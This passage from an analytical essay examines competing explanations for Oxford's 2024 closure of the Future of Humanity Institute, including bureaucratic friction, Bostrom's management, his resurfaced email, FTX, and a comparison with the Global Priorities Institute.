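The email therefore cannot explain the freeze or the departures of 2021 and 2022. It may have deepened the Faculty's hostility but did not create it. The cause of that hostility is less clear. In April 2024 Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, noted in a post reproduced by the Longterm Wiki that the Faculty had never made its reasons public.

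### Oxford's bureaucracy

FHI's former staff mostly blame the way Oxford works. When Pablo (2024) posted Sandberg's report on the EA Forum, one of them, Carrick Flynn, vouched for a story in it. A funder had awarded FHI a small grant and the university had approved it, but it took Flynn another 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. His colleagues called this amount of work "one Oxford". Flynn concluded that, after a struggle lasting years, "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

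Some of the delays had more serious consequences. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, but had to drop the expansion. He told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered to pay for it, but that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he meant to hire outside software engineers.

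FHI and the Faculty also wanted different things from research. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom wanted to hire quickly as his interests changed. He thought the Faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and, 40 years later, replacing them with someone who would teach the same thing. In his essay, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". By the end of the 2010s, FHI was larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

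Bureaucratic friction fits the dates well, since the trouble grew along with the institute, and a long enough freeze could have ended FHI without any scandal. The explanation also has some support from outside FHI, since an academic with links to the Faculty told Ough that paperwork had killed the institute. But most of the witnesses worked for FHI, and the Faculty has not given its side. Several witnesses said that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment. Friction also doesn't explain very well why the Faculty put up with a frozen FHI for about three years before deciding to let the last contracts lapse.

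### Bostrom's management

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI's dealings with the Faculty for four years and later became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the thread started by Pablo, another user wondered whether the Faculty had acted out of jealousy, fear for its reputation or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he would expect Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship to have been the biggest single contributor to the outcome, though he said the breakdown had not been one-sided. He thought he had partly repaired relations with the Faculty while he was there, which suggests that effort could improve them.

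FHI's offences were mostly small. According to Ough, the university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Once, FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. Such offences would not normally close a research institute, but an administrator who dealt with them every week might reasonably have become reluctant to do FHI any favours.

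FHI probably made matters worse when it tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt, a senior colleague who admired Bostrom, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but thought that his neglect of the university had damaged the institute. He sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. It eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

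The letter is good evidence about how Bostrom ran FHI, but it came too late to have caused the freeze. It also gave the Faculty a detailed criticism of him from one of his senior staff, though Ough does not say when the Faculty received it. If Bostrom is right about the lost year, the letter did FHI more measurable harm than anyone has shown the email did. But he has an obvious interest in blaming the letter's circulation rather than its contents.

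In a part of his report called "Where we failed", Sandberg accepted much of this criticism. He wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, and had not changed its informal structure gracefully as it grew. He added that FHI had several times made serious missteps by misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages. Sandberg was writing about communication within Oxford and may not have had the apology in mind, though it might seem to fit that description.

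The main weakness of blaming management is that the best-informed critics witnessed only part of what happened. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who offered his view of the closure as a prediction, had left years before the freeze, and Cotton-Barratt had left over two years before the contract decision. Their criticism also overlaps a good deal with the complaints about bureaucracy. A more diplomatic director might have kept the Faculty's goodwill, though that might have taken less diplomacy if the Faculty had been more flexible.

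### The email, FTX and FHI's reputation

The email was the second scandal to reach FHI in about three months. The first came in late 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have defrauded customers on a huge scale. He had been one of effective altruism's most important donors. FHI by then shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ough writes that FHI staff were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas that summer, when Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects.

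The email and the argument over Bostrom's apology plausibly mattered to Oxford. The Faculty Board publicly rejected his views in January 2023, and later that year the Faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. A former member of FHI told Ough that the email and the argument over the apology had further damaged the institute's reputation. An unpopular institute needs defenders inside its university, and defending FHI would have been harder after the Faculty had directed its students to welfare support because of something FHI's director had written.

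But nobody known to have taken part in the decision has said that reputation was a factor. The press did make the connection. Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* brought up both the email and FTX, and Ough says the Guardian revisited effective altruism's scandals in its report on the closure. Biopolitical Times suggested that Oxford was distancing itself from Bostrom's way of thinking. None of these articles offers evidence of why the Faculty acted.

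The case that FTX contributed to the closure is even weaker. Ough writes that one can "imagine the disgruntlement" among the philosophers, but this is a guess about their mood, and he does not report that anyone at Oxford raised FTX with FHI.

### What Oxford said

Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for closing FHI was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He had asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university had said it did not. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this.

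This is the only direct evidence on the question, and it is second-hand. Bostrom did not name the official who told him or produce a document. He benefits if people believe that bureaucracy, rather than his email, closed FHI. The denial would also have suited Oxford, true or not, because the university had just cleared him and its rules protect academics who hold unpopular opinions. Oxford's failure to contradict him is weak evidence for his account, since the university answered none of Ough's detailed questions.

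Oxford has been no more specific in public. It told Cherwell that it had taken a "difficult decision", and thanked FHI's researchers for their contribution. In a statement to the Oxford Times, it said that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Neither Oxford nor Bostrom appears to have given a fuller explanation since.

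The claim about bandwidth is somewhat believable. Even Sandberg, who was critical of the Faculty's administration, wrote that the Faculty had too little administrative capacity. But the claim would have been more convincing in 2019, when FHI had about 40 staff, than in 2023, when it had far fewer and could rarely hire. Ough also points out in his book that within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The Faculty may have found a new lab easier to run than FHI, but it evidently had room for another centre, so it may have lacked patience with FHI rather than administrative capacity.

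The closing statement on FHI's website doesn't mention the email, only administrative headwinds, the freeze, the contract decision and the closure. Sandberg doesn't mention it in the history and lessons sections of his report either, but this doesn't show that he thought it unimportant. He had circulated the apology himself, and he was writing a farewell to a place he loved. He also left out Bostrom's suspension, FTX and Cotton-Barratt's letter, and he warned readers that the report was neither unbiased nor complete.

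### The decision of late 2023

The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, a few months after the investigation cleared Bostrom. If the email had been the main reason for closing FHI, one might expect the Faculty to have acted during the uproar, or to have relented once he was cleared. It did neither, which fits a plan already under way. Oxford had been reviewing FHI's place in the university before the email came out, if the forum commenter who recalled being consulted is right.

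The length of FHI's contracts could also explain the date. Anyone who joined on a three-year contract just before the freeze would have reached the end of it in late 2023. Some of the remaining staff had been there much longer and must have had other terms, so this can only be part of the explanation. Still, the Faculty would probably have faced a decision about renewals around then even if nobody had found the email.

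The order of events is also compatible with the email having done lasting damage. The August finding did not oblige the Faculty to keep housing FHI, and its members could accept the finding and still be tired of Bostrom. They may also have thought it proper to wait for the result. In that case the email might even have delayed the closure, because closing FHI during the inquiry would have looked like punishing Bostrom before the verdict.

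Bostrom told Ough that he had expected a slower end, in which the Faculty would "let us bleed out", and that the closure came as a relief. His expectation is slight evidence that something made the Faculty act sooner, though it could have been the email, the review or impatience. Sandberg writes that the Faculty announced the contract decision in 2023, but Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to ask for his computer.

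Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI almost from the start, gave the eulogy at the staff's farewell in a pub. He called the closure "overdetermined", a term philosophers use for an event with more than one sufficient cause. Ough does not report which causes Ord had in mind. The freeze is the obvious candidate, since FHI could not have lasted indefinitely without new staff or new money. If the freeze was sufficient by itself, the closure did not depend on the email, though the email could still have affected the date and the chances of a rescue.

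### The attempts at a rescue

FHI's senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could have kept charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges or left the university altogether. It also held talks with the physics department about moving there.

The email can only have hurt these plans if they were still alive in January 2023. Ough places the discussions throughout FHI's difficult last years but gives no dates. The idea of a chief executive may go back to 2021, since it would have been a natural response to Cotton-Barratt's letter, but that is a guess. Preparations for working outside Oxford are slightly easier to date. A commenter in the thread started by Pablo found that a company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative had been registered in August 2023, with a director who had worked at FHI or the neighbouring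 Global Priorities Institute. Bostrom later listed himself as its principal researcher. So someone close to FHI seems to have been preparing an alternative before the Faculty made its decision about contracts. The investigation also ended in August 2023, but almost three years of the freeze had already given people at FHI enough reason to think of leaving.

The suspension would have hurt any plan still under discussion in 2023. FHI needed someone to negotiate for it, and Oxford had barred its director from doing so while he was suspended. A college or department would also have had to explain to its members why it was taking in an institute whose director was under investigation for racism. The August finding removed that difficulty, at least formally. The plan for a chief executive is a partial exception, since the affair strengthened the argument for taking management away from Bostrom.

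Ough's explanations for why the plans failed do not involve the email. Staff valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave. They suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough gives no evidence beyond their suspicion. FTX may have mattered more to these plans than it did to FHI's reputation. An independent FHI would have needed a funder, because it could not count on taking its unspent grant out of Oxford. Bankman-Fried had looked like an exceptionally promising one until FTX failed.

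By the end, Bostrom may not have much wanted FHI to be saved. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. Shortly before the closure he wrote on his website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", and complained that the Faculty's bureaucracy was increasingly stifling. He may have been hiding his disappointment, or the suspension may have worn him out. FHI depended so heavily on him that it was unlikely to survive if he no longer wanted to run it.

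### The Global Priorities Institute

The Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was founded in 2018 and worked on similar topics. GPI studied how to do the most good and published a great deal on longtermism and existential risk. It employed Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and a friend of Bankman-Fried, so it was at least as exposed to the FTX scandal as FHI was, but it stayed open for more than a year after FHI closed.

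GPI could also still raise money. Open Philanthropy supported it in February 2023, a month after the email came out and while FHI was under the freeze. It later recommended another £2.395 million, partly routed through Oxford. The Faculty was evidently not trying to get rid of everyone who worked on longtermism, and it could keep an institute despite longtermism's association with FTX.

GPI differed from FHI in ways that would have pleased the Faculty. Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible", meaning that ordinary academics could more easily see its work as research. It published in philosophy and economics journals. Its first director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor, and her successor, Eva Vivalt, was an economist. The comparison suggests that a longtermist institute could get on with the Faculty if its leaders worked in the usual academic way. GPI had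 neither Bostrom's email nor his history with the administrators, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the email from that of FHI's management. But the Faculty was already treating the two institutes differently in 2020.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, though Ough's book from that year still described it as a survivor. The institute gave no reason, so its closure may have had nothing to do with the Faculty. The closure still weakens any argument that FHI would have lasted if Bostrom had run it more like GPI, and it shows that an institute of this kind could close at Oxford without a scandal about its director.
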